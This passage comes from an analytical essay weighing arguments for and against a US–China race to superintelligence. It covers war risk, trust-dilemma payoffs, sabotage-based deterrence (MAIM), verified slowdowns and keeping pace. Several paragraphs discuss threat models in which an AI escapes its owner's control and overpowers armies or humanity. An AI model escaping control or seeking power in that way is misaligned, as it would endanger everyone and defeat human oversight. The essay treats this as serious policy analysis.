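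A race could also cause a war. It would put pressure on governments to automate their forces, perhaps including decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Inspectors can't measure AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack the other's data centres soon, because both have nuclear weapons and leaders still tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might cause similar alarm.

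Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race could end with nobody in control of the winning AI. Racing takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everyone. Rendall and colleagues accept that the size of this danger is unknown. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all.

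Even if the two governments stopped competing, companies would still build more powerful AI for profit, so some of this danger would exist without a race between countries. Only the part that racing adds counts against it, and Rendall and colleagues do not try to estimate that part.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of the argument for racing but tries to show that those premises defeat the argument. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If so, China has as strong a reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one.

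They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. First, China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. Second, the United States might hide its project, but China could see the enormous data centres it would need. Third, China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because stealing the research would erase the American lead, while being unable to steal it would give China more reason to attack.

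The same premises imply that winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. Such a large lead would probably require very sudden progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Even if control worked, the few people who commanded the AI could overpower the rest of their own country, and might end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

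Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Here are payoffs adapted from their example:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **You race** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect.

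That conclusion depends on the 0 in the table. Advocates of racing think that holding back while a rival builds superintelligence would be far worse than that. If that outcome is worth −50, holding back is the better choice only when a government is more than 86% sure that its rival is holding back too. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who are confident of controlling their own AI might well value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. This is the weakest part of their case, because that probability largely determines which game the governments are playing.

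Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a moratorium served a country's own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give these results:

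| Cost of catastrophe if the winner takes everything | Cost if the loser keeps 30% of the prize | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Above 5.9 | Both pause |

A country can pause more easily if it would lose less by coming second. Exaggerating the danger of a lag therefore makes a moratorium harder to reach. If the countries are unequal, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it, which is what critics of a pause fear. The model has only two countries, and each makes a single choice. Two of its creators are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

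### The case for speed

The best argument for racing is that one country's restraint does not stop others from developing the technology. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, after multiplying the rival's capability by a number that represents the intensity of the rivalry. Suppose that number is 1 and a country leads by 10 to 8. If it pauses while its rival reaches 12, its security falls from 2 to −2, even if the rival has become no more hostile.

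Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government might decide to build superintelligence. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. If the United States thinks those outcomes are equally bad, it should go ahead. The decision changes if human extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance, or if American restraint would bring the risk from China below 10%.

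A lead might also allow more time for safety. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a "healthy lead", part of which it could give up to do extra safety work. He proposed that, once clearly winning, it offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classes this plan with the "dominance doctrine", its name for the belief in a decisive strategic advantage.

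The race model partly supports Aschenbrenner, because in it a team with a large enough lead takes every precaution. But teams in the model get their leads by luck. A country has to go faster to get one, and its rival can speed up in response. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner also assumed China would not attack first and Washington would treat safety as an important goal. A government that has raced for years because every month mattered may find it hard to give up months of its lead for safety.

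Amodei now proposes slowing down. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how powerful ones might go wrong. By September 2026, he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, going fast early and slowing down later may be safer than moving at a steady pace, but this is an argument against racing now.

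A country can also protect its lead without going faster, by guarding its models against theft or keeping advanced chips from its rival. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. A lead protected this way gives them more room to be careful, although the rival is likely to see chip controls as hostile.

### Verified limits

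The most direct alternative to racing is for both sides to slow down, with each checking that the other does. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. The signatories said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools did not yet exist.

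Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project could meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. Satellites could detect the construction of these data centres, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring features built into chips could reveal more.

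The main objection is that the most important progress may be invisible from outside. Satellite images could not have revealed what METR learned inside Anthropic, and a foreign inspector with that kind of access could learn valuable secrets. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how badly an agreement can fail without good inspection.

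The terms of a slowdown are also a problem. Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown but also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. A slowdown on those terms could keep China in second place, so Beijing has reason to refuse even if it fears uncontrolled AI.

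Rendall and colleagues suggest that sharing safety research would be easier, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such methods requires no inspections, but it does not slow any country's AI development.

### Deterrence by sabotage

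*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that does not depend on trust. Schmidt and Wang had earlier urged Washington to compete harder with China in AI. The three argue that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling training runs, then perhaps with open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, and no country would try because it would expect this response. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the leading AI powers' situation.

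To keep it stable, they want governments to say clearly how they would respond to which actions, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Countries would still compete to make chips and use AI in their economies and armed forces.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Its historical examples include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's, though North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

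*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the most serious objection. Better security may eventually make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile strikes. Against a country with nuclear weapons, that threat is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous. AI also improves gradually, so governments may not agree on when ordinary research has become a bid for dominance. A country that was attacked could see the attack as the start of a war, even if the attacker considered it a justified response.

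### Keeping pace

A more modest policy is to stay close to the technological frontier without trying to dominate anyone. Bauschard argues that democracies need enough technological, economic and military strength to deter aggression and defend themselves, but questions whether they need an overwhelming lead. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Under this policy, a government would put more effort into using AI widely, securing its computers and protecting its nuclear deterrent, and less into building the most powerful model first. Britain's defence in 1940 offers some support for this policy.

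The main objection is that a country keeping pace has to move as fast as its fastest rival. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a country three months behind may have to race to keep the gap from growing. Each government may also overestimate the other, as the United States did during the missile gap, and speed up to match progress that has not happened.

Whether the policy eases a race or intensifies it depends partly on the margin each side wants. The United States and China could both meet a goal of being no more than three months behind, but they could not both be three months ahead.
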